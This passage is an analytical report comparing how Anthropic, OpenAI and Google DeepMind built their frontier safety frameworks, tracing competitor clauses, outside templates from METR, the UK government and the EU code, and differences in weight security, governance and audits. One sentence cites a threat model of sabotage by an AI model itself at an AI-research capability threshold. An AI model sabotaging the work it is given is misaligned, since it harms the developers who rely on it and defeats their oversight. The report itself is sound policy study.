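However, the promise to delay has become much narrower. Under RSP 2.0, if a model in training was at least as capable as one that required ASL-3 security, Anthropic would pause training until that security was in place and adequate for the new model. This commitment did not depend on Anthropic's competitors. Under the new policy, Anthropic must delay only if it is clearly ahead or if all its relevant competitors are careful.

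Suppose Anthropic and two competitors are about to build highly capable models at the same time, and one of the competitors has poor safeguards. Neither of Anthropic's promises to delay applies, because one holds only if Anthropic is clearly ahead and the other only if all of its competitors are careful. Footnote 18 was written for this situation, which is probably more likely than either of the cases in which Anthropic must wait.

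RSP 3.4 narrows this further by counting a model as "highly capable" only if it crosses the threshold for automated AI research. A model that could help design a new biological weapon but could not automate Anthropic's research would not trigger either promise. In July 2026, Anthropic clarified that a model doesn't cross the threshold if overall AI progress is constant or slowing, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI tools.

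In April 2026, Anthropic added that the listed situations did not prevent it from pausing in others, and that it "would strongly consider" doing so to make its models safer. It described this change as mostly a clarification, which seems right, because a company can always choose to pause and outsiders could not check whether it had strongly considered doing so.

The new Risk Reports keep part of footnote 18. If Anthropic judges that the industry-wide risk is high and goes ahead partly because its own contribution is small, it must compare its capabilities and safeguards with its competitors' and explain how the comparison affected its decision. It must also describe the benefits of continuing and what it has done to raise public awareness and encourage regulation. Even when its marginal risk is low, Anthropic promises to acknowledge models that pose a significant risk in absolute terms.

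These duties are more detailed than the old ones. But in 2024 Anthropic promised to "invest significantly" in making the case for regulation, whereas it now has to report the steps it took, with no stated minimum.

### Did the labs borrow the clause?

OpenAI's clause resembles Anthropic's footnote in structure. Both apply when a rival reaches a dangerous level of capability without comparable safeguards. Both labs reason that their own safeguards would then achieve less, and allow themselves to lower them if they make an open acknowledgement. OpenAI probably had access to the footnote, since it linked to RSP 2.1 and Anthropic's change log mentions no change to the footnote in that version.

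But OpenAI doesn't credit Anthropic for the clause, and the two passages share little distinctive wording. Anthropic's text also lacks OpenAI's requirements to confirm the rival's conduct and to stay more protective. The similar structure is somewhat better evidence of borrowing than timing alone, and Anthropic is a likely source for the basic arrangement. Still, any company that worries about losing to a less careful competitor could come up with the same exception on its own.

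Google probably developed its version independently. In February 2025 it reasoned that some safeguards work only if everyone adopts them, while Anthropic had reasoned that its own models would add little to a danger that a rival had created. The only evidence that Google took the idea from Anthropic is that Anthropic published first.

Anthropic's 2026 policy is closer to Google's text from a year earlier than to Anthropic's own footnote. Google had described certain safeguards as "recommendations for the industry collectively" and made its own adoption of the protocols conditional. Anthropic published "recommendations for industry-wide safety" and declined to follow them alone. The similarity is suggestive, but the wording is ordinary and Anthropic's policy doesn't mention Google. Unlike Google, Anthropic also specified what it would do on its own for each threshold. By the time Anthropic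 published its policy, Google had removed its conditional wording.

### Has any lab used its clause?

No lab is confirmed to have reduced its safeguards because of a competitor's conduct, but the labs' disclosure rules make it hard to be certain. Anthropic's record is the easiest to check. In February 2026 it said that the situation it feared, in which a careful developer pauses while others press ahead without strong safeguards, "has not yet arisen". It repeated this in July. In its change log up to then, Anthropic did not attribute any reduction in safeguards to a particular competitor's conduct.

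In May 2025, while the footnote was apparently still in force, Anthropic weakened one requirement by excluding sophisticated insiders from the people ASL-3 security had to stop. Anthropic said its threat models did not justify the protection. The main danger from weapons knowledge was that many people might get access to an unguarded model, which was more likely to happen through a jailbreak than through theft by one of a few employees. This reasoning did not involve competitors.

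OpenAI would have to announce any adjustment under its "Marginal risk" section. In the summer of 2026, when Astra was approaching the Critical threshold, it presented its changes as a tightening of its standards, whereas the clause allows it to loosen them. Competitors could still have influenced its decisions less openly, since its advisory group is supposed to consider their models whenever it judges a set of safeguards. Google can make the same comparison in a safety case and has not committed to publishing it, so it could base a decision on a rival's weak safeguards without anyone outside the company knowing.

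## How much of the likeness comes from shared templates and rules?

Anthropic was the first of the three labs to publish a competitor clause, but METR had suggested one to developers in general a year earlier. Several other shared features also first appeared in a guide or a government paper. These outside texts account for most of the outline that the three frameworks share, but for much less of the detail, such as Google's sixfold buffer or the two reports that OpenAI adopted.

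### METR's guide

In September 2023, METR asked developers to cover five subjects in a responsible scaling policy:

- Limits: which observations would show that it is unsafe to go on building more capable models.
- Protections: which existing measures the developer needs to contain the risk.
- Evaluation: how the developer will catch early warning signs of a dangerous ability.
- Response: whether the developer will pause if a model's abilities outgrow the protections.
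- Accountability: how outsiders can tell whether the developer is keeping its commitments.

All three labs covered these subjects in their first frameworks, although Google was still exploring how to involve outsiders. METR also offered sample language for each component. It wanted a policy that people could support whether they favoured a moratorium on AI development or thought it was too early to worry. Both groups could accept a rule that stopped a developer only if tests found a dangerous ability.

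METR hoped the policies would spread. It thought that more than one developer could realistically adopt a reasonably strong policy within a few months, and that outsiders could then compare and criticise the policies. OpenAI published its framework that December, and METR compared the three labs' policies in August 2024.

METR had already been consulting several organisations about such policies, and had advised Anthropic, when Anthropic published its policy a week before METR's guide. The two texts therefore came out of the same discussions, and the earlier date doesn't make Anthropic the source.

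METR also addressed the fear that cautious developers would slow down while careless ones rushed ahead. It suggested an exception for a developer that considered the risk from its competitors unacceptably high and had exhausted other ways of preventing it, including intensive campaigning for regulation. That developer could continue to build more capable models, but it would have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that it was using the exception and that its work was no longer safe.

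Anthropic's 2024 footnote is much like this exception. Both apply when other developers create a serious danger, and both require the developer to acknowledge the risk from AI systems, including its own. But METR wanted the developer to exhaust its efforts at persuasion first, whereas Anthropic promised to invest in them if it lowered its safeguards. Anthropic says it designed its policy in the spirit of METR's framework and links to this guide, so METR is a more likely source for the footnote than any competitor.

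The evidence that METR influenced the other two clauses is weaker. METR's exception includes nothing like OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the careless rival. Neither OpenAI nor Google adopted the duty to admit that its work was no longer safe.

### The British menu

In September 2023, Britain's technology secretary asked leading AI companies to publish their safety policies. The companies did so on 27 October, according to the UK government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*, a few days before the AI safety summit at Bletchley Park.

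The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) came out on the same day. It offered nine sets of practices as a "potential menu" and did not require any of them. The most relevant set, responsible capability scaling, largely overlaps with METR's guide. Companies would set risk thresholds in advance, commit to safeguards at each one and prepare to pause if the safeguards weren't ready.

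Some of the paper's suggestions came close to features that the labs published later. It suggested that companies could act at "intentionally lower buffer thresholds" to avoid overshooting a threshold, and could tell the public about a model's capabilities and risks both before and after safety measures. Seven weeks later, OpenAI published its two grades for each category of risk, one before safeguards and one after.

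The government also suggested that companies inform the authorities twice about a model that reached a threshold. The first message would include the proposed safeguards. The second would come before deployment, once the company had put the safeguards in place and assessed the remaining risk. This resembles the sequence of Anthropic's two reports, but the government didn't propose a pair of internal documents with separate arguments.

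Before a training run, companies could give the authorities an overall safety assessment explaining why the run was "sufficiently low-risk to execute". OpenAI proposed the same basic idea almost three years later, calling it a safety case for training.

Not all these practices were British inventions. The government said some companies were already using some of them, and it had consulted companies as well as researchers. Anthropic's sixfold buffer, for instance, had been public for five weeks when the paper recommended lower thresholds. The paper may have passed Anthropic's idea on to other labs in more general terms.

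An earlier government initiative helps explain why all three labs' first frameworks included self-replication. METR's guide notes that several companies had already made a commitment, announced by the White House, to test for it. The labs therefore had a common reason to include it before they read one another's policies.

### Seoul and the Frontier Model Forum

In the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, published on 21 May 2024, sixteen companies each agreed to publish a safety framework and say at what point they would consider a risk intolerable. Freshfields' *Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*, a law firm's summary, adds that they promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that point. They were to publish the details of their thresholds before the next summit, in France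 in early 2025.

These commitments cannot explain why OpenAI and Anthropic had frameworks, since both companies published theirs in 2023. Google published its framework four days before the commitments appeared. It may have been preparing for the summit, since a company normally knows what it is about to sign, but the timing is the only evidence of that.

The effect of the Seoul promise is easier to see at other companies. METR compared three policies in August 2024 and twelve in March 2025, by which time four more companies had joined the original sixteen signatories. *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR's index of the published documents, lists six signatories without a framework. Of the rest, IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covered AI on its devices. The other twelve had a framework of the kind METR compares, and three of them had one before the promise.

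The Frontier Model Forum, to which all three labs belong, published its *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* in June 2025, two months after OpenAI's second framework. The report examines why companies concentrate on certain extreme risks and how they set thresholds for them.

On its page for the report, the Frontier Model Forum lists four features of risks that suit these frameworks: the model adds to the danger from existing tools, the harm could be severe, there is a credible path to it, and the effects could be immediate or irreversible. These closely match the four criteria that Meta published in February and OpenAI adapted in April. The Forum calls its report a survey of common practice, so it probably recorded this likeness after the fact. A company writing its first framework now could take the criteria from the Forum without reading Meta's or OpenAI's.

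### What the labs acknowledge

The labs credit different sources. Anthropic names its advisers, METR's framework, and policy proposals in the UK, the EU and the US. It also says that its 2024 policy helps it keep the promises it made to the White House and at Seoul. Its 2023 framework was the first, so it had no competitor's framework to credit. By October 2024 there were two, and Anthropic credited neither.

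The first footnote in the 2024 edition of Google's framework links to the UK paper, METR's guide, Anthropic's policy and OpenAI's page on preparedness. In the sentence above it, Google says the framework draws on a wider conversation about "Responsible Capability Scaling". Google uses this British government phrase rather than METR's "responsible scaling policies", even when thanking METR for its expertise.

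Google then lists the four core components of the approach: identifying dangerous capability levels, finding ways to detect them, preparing safeguards in advance and involving outsiders where appropriate. All four are in the UK paper. This overlap and the borrowed phrase make it likely that the paper shaped how Google described its project. But the paper contains no numbers, so Google must have got its sixfold buffer elsewhere.

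OpenAI mostly credits other companies, citing "updated frameworks from industry peers". It also credits publications from outside researchers, whom it doesn't name, and says its risk assessments take account of relevant "legal and policy mandates". Governments may therefore have influenced the framework, but the statement doesn't show where.

These acknowledgements show that all three labs looked at what outside groups were doing, but they are too imprecise to establish where any particular feature came from. If an outside template existed before a lab adopted a feature, the lab could plausibly have taken the feature from that template rather than from another lab.

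### Two tests for a shared template

An outside text can explain a shared feature only if it contained the feature before a lab adopted it. This explanation is more likely if companies other than the three labs also have the feature. A widely read guide should influence many companies, while a feature that passed from one lab to another may be rare elsewhere.

| Element | Did an outside text contain it first? | Do companies outside the three labs have it? |
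|---|---|---|
| Capability and safeguards reports | Only in part. The UK paper suggested two messages to governments. | METR does not list them as a common element. |
| Safety cases | Yes. The UK paper suggested justifying each training run, and researchers described the full method in March 2024. | METR does not list them as a common element. |
| Early-warning thresholds | Yes. Researchers proposed early warnings in May 2023, and METR and the UK government repeated the idea before OpenAI and Google adopted it. | Six of nine say when or how often they test, which is a looser commitment. |
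| Research tiers | No. The UK paper encouraged research on risks but proposed no list of risks awaiting thresholds. | Meta has one, partly in OpenAI's words, since 2026. |
| AI research thresholds | Only in part. METR named the danger in 2023 but gave no measure of it. | Magic, Microsoft and Amazon cover the risk. |
| Competitor clauses | Yes. METR suggested one in 2023. | METR does not list them as a common element. |

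The second column relies on METR's March 2025 comparison, except for Meta's later framework. METR looked for nine common elements, such as deployment safeguards and conditions for halting development, but not for safety cases, separate reports or competitor clauses. Some companies may therefore have these even though METR doesn't list them.

The second test is also weaker if a company outside the three labs copied one of them, as some may have, because its framework is then not independent evidence of a template. Microsoft grades capabilities as low, medium, high or critical, the same four words OpenAI used in 2023. Amazon's term "Critical Capability Thresholds" closely resembles Google's "Critical Capability Levels". Neither match proves borrowing, but each company published its framework after the lab whose wording it resembles.

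The tests point in different directions for automated AI research. Half of the twelve companies in METR's comparison covered this risk, including three outside the three labs, which suggests a common source. But METR's guide mentioned it only as an example of a danger that might need extreme protection, perhaps even an indefinite pause. The guide set no threshold for how fast progress would have to become or how much work a model would have to do. Companies could have taken the concern from METR, but they had to get the thresholds elsewhere or work them out themselves.

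METR's comparisons seem to show the likeness growing. Between the March and December 2025 versions, the number of companies with conditions for halting deployment rose from eight to nine, the number with conditions for halting development from seven to eight, and the number covering accountability from ten to twelve. The number with capability thresholds stayed at nine.

Part of this change may come from how METR read the documents. METR added Meta to the companies that say how often they test, although Meta did not publish its next framework until April 2026. METR also added cyber operations to the risks that Anthropic covers, although Anthropic had listed them for study since October 2024. But for OpenAI, it counted only the three Tracked Categories and left out the Research Categories. The tables are a good guide to broad subjects, but they mix risks that have full thresholds with risks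 that a lab has promised to study, so small changes in the totals are poor evidence of convergence.

### Rules, imitation and professional norms

In *The Iron Cage Revisited* (1983), the sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell identified three reasons why organisations in the same field become so alike. Organisations respond to pressure from governments and others they depend on. When uncertain what to do, they imitate organisations that seem successful or legitimate. Their staff also bring in shared ideas from their training and professional networks. DiMaggio and Powell warned that these processes overlap in practice, and argued that organisations can grow alike without becoming more efficient.

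Government pressure best explains the wave of frameworks after Seoul, but it does not explain any of the six elements in the table well. The public commitments left companies to design their own thresholds and procedures, including whether to write one report or two.

Imitation under uncertainty fits OpenAI's two reports, which OpenAI openly compares with Anthropic's. It also fits Google's sixfold buffer, since nobody knew the right size and Anthropic had already published a number. Both cases also support the warning about efficiency. Google adopted the number without the shorter testing interval that made Anthropic's rule work, and OpenAI adopted the reports without Anthropic's burden of proof.

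Shared professional norms better explain safety cases, which engineers used long before any AI lab did. They also explain the general idea of an early warning, since staff from all three labs helped write the paper that proposed it. They probably explain the concern about automated AI research too, although the labs argued for it in different ways.

Competitor clauses fit the theory less well. Anthropic's footnote probably reflects METR's advice, which would count as a professional norm. But every lab also has a commercial reason to want such an exception, so the fact that METR proposed it first is weaker evidence of where OpenAI's and Google's clauses came from.

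The origin of research tiers, which list subjects for further study, is the hardest to determine. No outside text contained one before October 2024, so Anthropic could not have copied a published template. OpenAI may have imitated Anthropic, but both companies also worried about risks they could not yet measure, and such a list is an obvious response.

### Staff and joint forums

People as well as documents connected the organisations. METR credited Paul Christiano with much of the intellectual content of responsible scaling policies. He had worked on AI alignment at OpenAI before founding ARC. METR also thanked Holden Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic in early 2025, for help with the guide's framing. Jan Leike, who had co-led an OpenAI team on controlling very advanced AI, moved to Anthropic in May 2024.

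Google has a similar connection to outside research. Allan Dafoe, who helped lead work on its first framework, had earlier founded the Centre for the Governance of AI, whose researchers wrote Google's main reference on safety cases. These careers show that the same people knew several of the organisations from the inside, but not that anyone carried a particular provision from one framework to another.

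METR predicted that people who had put these policies into practice would become valuable to those writing later standards and regulations, partly as "people to hire". The UK paper encouraged companies to share lessons about assessing and reducing risks, but warned against giving some firms privileged information that could help them compete.

The Frontier Model Forum gives the labs a more regular channel for discussion. Anthropic says that conversations there helped it decide which capabilities to prioritise. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that assesses AI companies' safety practices, reports that Anthropic keeps a list of specific CBRN capabilities that would call for stronger safeguards. Anthropic shares the list only with selected organisations, including the Forum and the AI Safety Institute.

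So at least one of the labs' industry partners has seen definitions more detailed than anything in Anthropic's public policy. Staff at OpenAI or Google may not have seen them, but the published frameworks are still an incomplete record of what the labs could have learned from one another.

### The European code and California's law

All six elements in the table were in at least one lab's framework by April 2025, before the first of the new legal texts was final. That text was the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which followed in July. Companies can sign it to show they are meeting their duties under the AI Act. California's SB 53 became law in September.

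METR's December comparison quotes the main provisions on thresholds. Under the European code, a company defines measurable tiers of model capability for each systemic risk it has identified, including at least one tier the model has not yet reached. California requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a framework. They must describe how they set and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk, but can decide how high the thresholds are.

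Astra is already at the Critical level for cybersecurity, the highest that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines. If OpenAI relied on those thresholds alone to satisfy the code, the rule about an unreached tier would require it to add a cyber tier above Critical, either in the Preparedness Framework or in its separate compliance document. A new level above Critical would therefore be weak evidence that OpenAI had copied a competitor.

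The same rule, which requires a tier that the model has not yet reached, doesn't explain Google's Tracked Capability Levels, although Google added them after the code appeared. These levels lie below the critical levels. If a model has not reached the critical level, that level already meets the requirement. If the model has reached it, the model has also passed the lower level, so adding the lower level does not help.

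European rules are a much better explanation for Google's addition of harmful manipulation to its framework in September 2025. The European code names four risks for all companies that sign it: cyber offence, CBRN risk, loss of control and harmful manipulation. METR's sample framework, which follows the code, includes all four among its headings. Google gave its new domain exactly the same name as the code's fourth risk and added it about ten weeks after the final code appeared.

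Google may still have chosen the domain for its own reasons, and it developed its own tests. But OpenAI had just dropped persuasion and Anthropic had declined to include it in 2024, so Google had a current example to follow in the code but not in either lab's framework.

The sample framework also has a section on safety margins. By the time the final code came out, all three labs had removed their fixed buffers or testing intervals, or were removing them. If one of them now publishes a buffer again, the source is more likely to be the European rules and the templates built on them than a competitor's old policy.

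Google's recent versions are harder to interpret than the other two labs' because Google appears not to keep a separate document for its legal duties. A new provision could be a response to a regulator, an idea from a competitor or Google's own work, and readers can't tell which from its place in the text. A change in Anthropic's or OpenAI's voluntary framework is more likely to reflect a choice, though the law may have influenced it.

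The rules may also contain ideas that began at the labs. Anthropic said in 2024 that it hoped its policy would serve as a prototype for other companies and potentially inform regulators. METR had described voluntary policies as a testbed for future regulation. If a law incorporates a practice from Anthropic's policy, a competitor can adopt that practice from the law without ever having read the policy.

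## Which features did the labs not take from one another?

Templates, rules and imitation explain much of what the three frameworks have in common, but large parts of them remain different. Counting only the shared features overstates borrowing, because a lab that took one provision in twenty from a competitor then looks like a lab that took one in two. In April 2025, OpenAI adopted the two reports in Anthropic's policy, but not its list of the thieves that security must stop, its officer in charge of the whole policy or its yearly compliance review by outsiders.

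Shared headings can make the frameworks look more alike than they are. Nearly every company in METR's comparison covered the security of model weights, but the three labs' rules for it are very different.

### Three ways to protect the weights

Google recommends a level from RAND's security scale for each of its misuse and AI research thresholds. The levels measure how well a developer protects its weights from theft, and a higher level should keep out more capable attackers. Google follows the goals and principles of each level but not the concrete measures in RAND's report, since it expects the right measures to change as research advances. In version 3.0, Google gave some examples of its own:

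| Security level | Google's thresholds at this level, September 2025 | Examples of measures |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Help with weapons or cyberattacks; harmful manipulation | Access controls, physical security, secure storage, detection of suspicious activity |
| 3 | Substantial acceleration of AI progress | The same, plus measures to stop anyone getting access alone or moving data out |
| 4 | Full automation of AI research | The same, plus isolation of the weights and stronger data-centre security |

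Google sets a model's security level by considering how dangerous the model is, who might steal it and how much tight security would slow innovation, so a more dangerous model doesn't automatically get a higher level. It thought level 2 was enough for a model that helps people make weapons, since the people who would gain most from that help were unlikely to be very capable thieves. But a skilled criminal group could steal the weights and sell them to people who couldn't have stolen them themselves.

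Google narrowed this gap in April 2026 with Security Level 2+, its own addition to RAND's second level. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* lists some of the new measures, including background checks for staff with sensitive access, teams dedicated to insider risk, and 24-hour incident response. Google also plans to test its defences with exercises that simulate well-resourced attackers.

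Anthropic defined its ASL-3 security standard in 2024 by naming the attackers it had to stop. They included politically motivated hackers, organised criminals, terrorists, corporate spies, most Anthropic employees, and state programmes that attack many targets indiscriminately. State programmes that specifically target Anthropic were out of scope, as were about ten non-state groups with the resources of a state. Anthropic expected its tests to confirm that the model would not make these attackers much more dangerous. Like Google, it left out the possibility of their passing the weights on to someone else. Anthropic cited RAND's report only as one of several guides to consult.

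OpenAI applies the same list of controls to every model at the High threshold, including layered defences, strict limits on access, checks on suppliers and regular outside audits. It aligns them with standards such as ISO 27001, SOC 2 and the US government's FedRAMP, which cover ordinary computer systems as well as AI. OpenAI says the controls should protect against "external and internal adversaries" but doesn't say how capable those adversaries might be. Its 2023 beta framework was closer to Anthropic's approach. In one example, OpenAI would protect a highly persuasive model from the "relevant actors", probably including foreign disinformation groups.

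The three frameworks differ in how they address theft by insiders. Suppose a rival company bribes a skilled engineer at each lab to copy the weights of a model that helps novices make weapons. Since May 2025, Anthropic's ASL-3 standard has not required protection against sophisticated insiders, and this engineer may count as one. Google's level 2+ is meant to deal with insiders. OpenAI's access limits and monitoring should make the theft harder, but OpenAI doesn't specify in its framework whether they must stop an engineer this skilled.

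Google strengthened its protection against insiders eleven months after Anthropic narrowed its own. The two labs also disagreed about why to guard models that can do AI research. Anthropic said in 2025 that the main danger at its lower threshold for such models was sabotage by the AI itself, which generally doesn't depend on theft. Google recommended its highest levels of security for these models because a thief could use one to build more powerful AI.

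Anthropic's guides and OpenAI's standards overlap somewhat. Both companies mention SOC 2, the Cloud Security Alliance's work on AI, and a catalogue of controls from the US standards agency NIST. But security teams in many industries use such sources, so the overlap is poor evidence that either lab copied the other.

### Who runs the framework?

The labs also gave different people the job of running their frameworks. At Anthropic, much of that job falls to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who approves reports, checks major contracts against the policy, makes sure the work has enough resources and decides how to interpret ambiguous passages. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body outside the company's management, advises on changes to the policy. Anthropic must now also brief the Trust regularly on its models and their risks.

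OpenAI uses a committee, the Safety Advisory Group, whose members serve for one year and whose chair has the final say within the group. Company leadership appoints the members and the chair, and can make decisions without them. In the beta, OpenAI promised to consult its board on these appointments, but it left that promise out of version 2. Version 2 assigns oversight of leadership's decisions to the board's Safety and Security Committee, which is not equivalent to Anthropic's Trust because it consists of directors.

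Google's governance arrangements became harder to follow over time. In February 2025, Google named three councils that might approve its response to a warning: the Google DeepMind AGI Safety Council, the Google DeepMind Responsibility and Safety Council, and the Google Trust & Compliance Council. The AGI Safety Council would also periodically review how Google carried out the framework. By September, Google referred only to the "appropriate" governance function or bodies.

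Google added a governance section in version 3.1, but *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls it "thin" because Google says only that it has allocated responsibilities and has procedures for escalating problems. Judging by this description, outsiders learn less from the section about who makes decisions than they did from two sentences published in February 2025.

In all these arrangements, specialists advise, senior managers decide and someone above the managers oversees them. Most large companies work this way, so the similarity is no reason to suspect borrowing. The bodies differ in who appoints their members, how long those members serve and whether the body is part of the company.

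### Outside checks

In 2024, Anthropic promised to commission a third-party review about once a year of whether it had followed the main procedures in its safety policy. It said nobody had done this before for such a policy. The reviewers can establish, for example, whether the board received a report before a model's release, but they don't judge whether the report was right about the model. The promise is still in version 3.4 of the policy.

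OpenAI's beta had almost the reverse. Independent auditors would check the evaluations behind its Scorecard by repeating them or reviewing the methods. They might find that OpenAI had rated a model's risk too low, but they weren't responsible for checking whether staff had followed the rest of the framework.

OpenAI dropped these audits in version 2, along with the Scorecard. It now promises outside tests of a model's capabilities or safeguards only if it decides that a deployment warrants them and suitable testers are available. It still requires regular outside audits of its security controls, but neither version provides for an outside review of whether OpenAI follows the framework as a whole.

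In version 3.0 of its framework, Google promised to assess its adherence at least once a year and have its own governance bodies review the result. Google says the assessment will also examine how well the framework manages "systemic risk", a term from European AI law, so that law is a likelier source for the commitment than Anthropic's review.

### Staff reports

The provisions on staff reporting match most closely in wording. Anthropic's 2024 policy let employees report possible breaches anonymously to the Responsible Scaling Officer and protected them from retaliation. Reports about the officer's own conduct could go to a board member. Anthropic has since given staff a choice of recipients, including at least one executive who does not report to the officer.

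In April 2025, OpenAI added a passage on noncompliance that closely matches one in Anthropic's policy. Both companies promise to investigate "any reported or otherwise identified potential instances of noncompliance with this policy" and to take "appropriate and proportional corrective action" if a report proves correct. OpenAI's beta framework contained nothing similar. Anthropic's policy is the most likely source, because OpenAI linked to it in the April 2025 document and two long matches in adjoining promises are unlikely to be chance. Both companies could have taken the passage from a common source, though, since corporate lawyers reuse standard language.

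OpenAI probably borrowed only Anthropic's wording on staff reports. Its framework refers employees to a separate Raising Concerns Policy, which seems to date from October 2024, so OpenAI apparently had a reporting channel before it wrote that part of the framework. It didn't copy Anthropic's promise of anonymity or its special route for complaints about the person in charge, though the separate policy may cover both. The two 2025 editions of Google DeepMind's framework don't mention staff reports, but a company of Google's size presumably has general channels for them.

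### Safety drills

OpenAI's beta framework required safety drills at least once a year, to build "muscle memory" for emergencies and to find out how staff would respond under business or cultural pressure. In October 2024, Anthropic also promised exercises, to prepare for pausing training when a model reaches a threshold, for security incidents involving model weights, and for severe jailbreaks of deployed models.

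The two provisions share no distinctive wording, and emergency exercises are common in many industries, so there is little reason to think that one lab copied the other. Neither commitment lasted in its original form. OpenAI "deprioritized" its drills in April 2025, saying that continuous red-teaming and assessment of safeguards would be more durable. These are useful for finding problems such as a failing filter, but they don't replace a drill, which tests whether staff know who may shut the model down in an emergency. Anthropic no longer includes readiness exercises among its governance commitments.

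### Do cheap features travel?

These differences may exist because labs copy procedural features that take little work and leave out those that take a lot of work or are specific to one company. A Safeguards Report takes some staff time, whereas Anthropic estimates that ASL-3 security would take 5–10% of employees, or 50 to 100 people in a company of 1,000.

| Feature | Cost to a lab that adopts it | Did another lab take it? | Does it fit the explanation? |
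|---|---|---|---|
| Capability and safeguards reports | Low | Yes, OpenAI says its adoption parallels Anthropic's policy. | Yes |
| Sixfold safety buffer | Low on paper, but a warning can delay training | Google probably did. | Partly |
| Wording on noncompliance | Almost none | OpenAI probably did. | Yes, although it concerns governance |
| Anthropic's list of attackers | High | No | Yes |
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | A new body with powers over the company | No | Yes |
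| Yearly compliance review | Low compared with security | No | No |
| Safety drills | Low | There is no good evidence of it. | No |
| RAND level 4 for automated AI research | Very high | Anthropic recommends it too. | Only if advice counts as cheap |

Even with the reports and the buffer, OpenAI and Google left Anthropic's more demanding conditions behind, which also fits the explanation.

RAND security level 4 may be an exception. In February 2025, Google recommended it for full automation of AI research and stressed that the whole field had to adopt it. Anthropic now recommends that the whole industry adopt roughly the same level for automated research. It may have taken the idea from Google, but it had already cited RAND's report in 2024, so the two labs may simply have used the same scale. Anthropic also hasn't promised to reach level 4 itself, which would be far more expensive than recommending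 it. Its own plan is to complete ambitious research projects on security.

The compliance review is a more serious problem for the explanation, because it would cost far less than strong security and neither competitor has adopted it. Perhaps the labs are reluctant to adopt features that let somebody else find them at fault. That would also explain why OpenAI left out Anthropic's burden of proof, since a lab that has to prove its model safe can fail to do so. It does not explain the drills, which a lab can run in private and which OpenAI itself proposed and then gave up.

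The sample is small, and OpenAI has published only one new edition in which it could have borrowed from Anthropic's 2024 policy. OpenAI may have considered and rejected a compliance review, or it may never have discussed one.

The evidence is also biased, because borrowed wording is easy to find in a published framework, while borrowed security practices may leave no trace there. If an engineer moved from Anthropic to OpenAI and set up the same system for isolating weights, OpenAI's framework might mention only "workload isolation", a phrase any security team could have written. Labs may therefore borrow costly features more often than the documents show.
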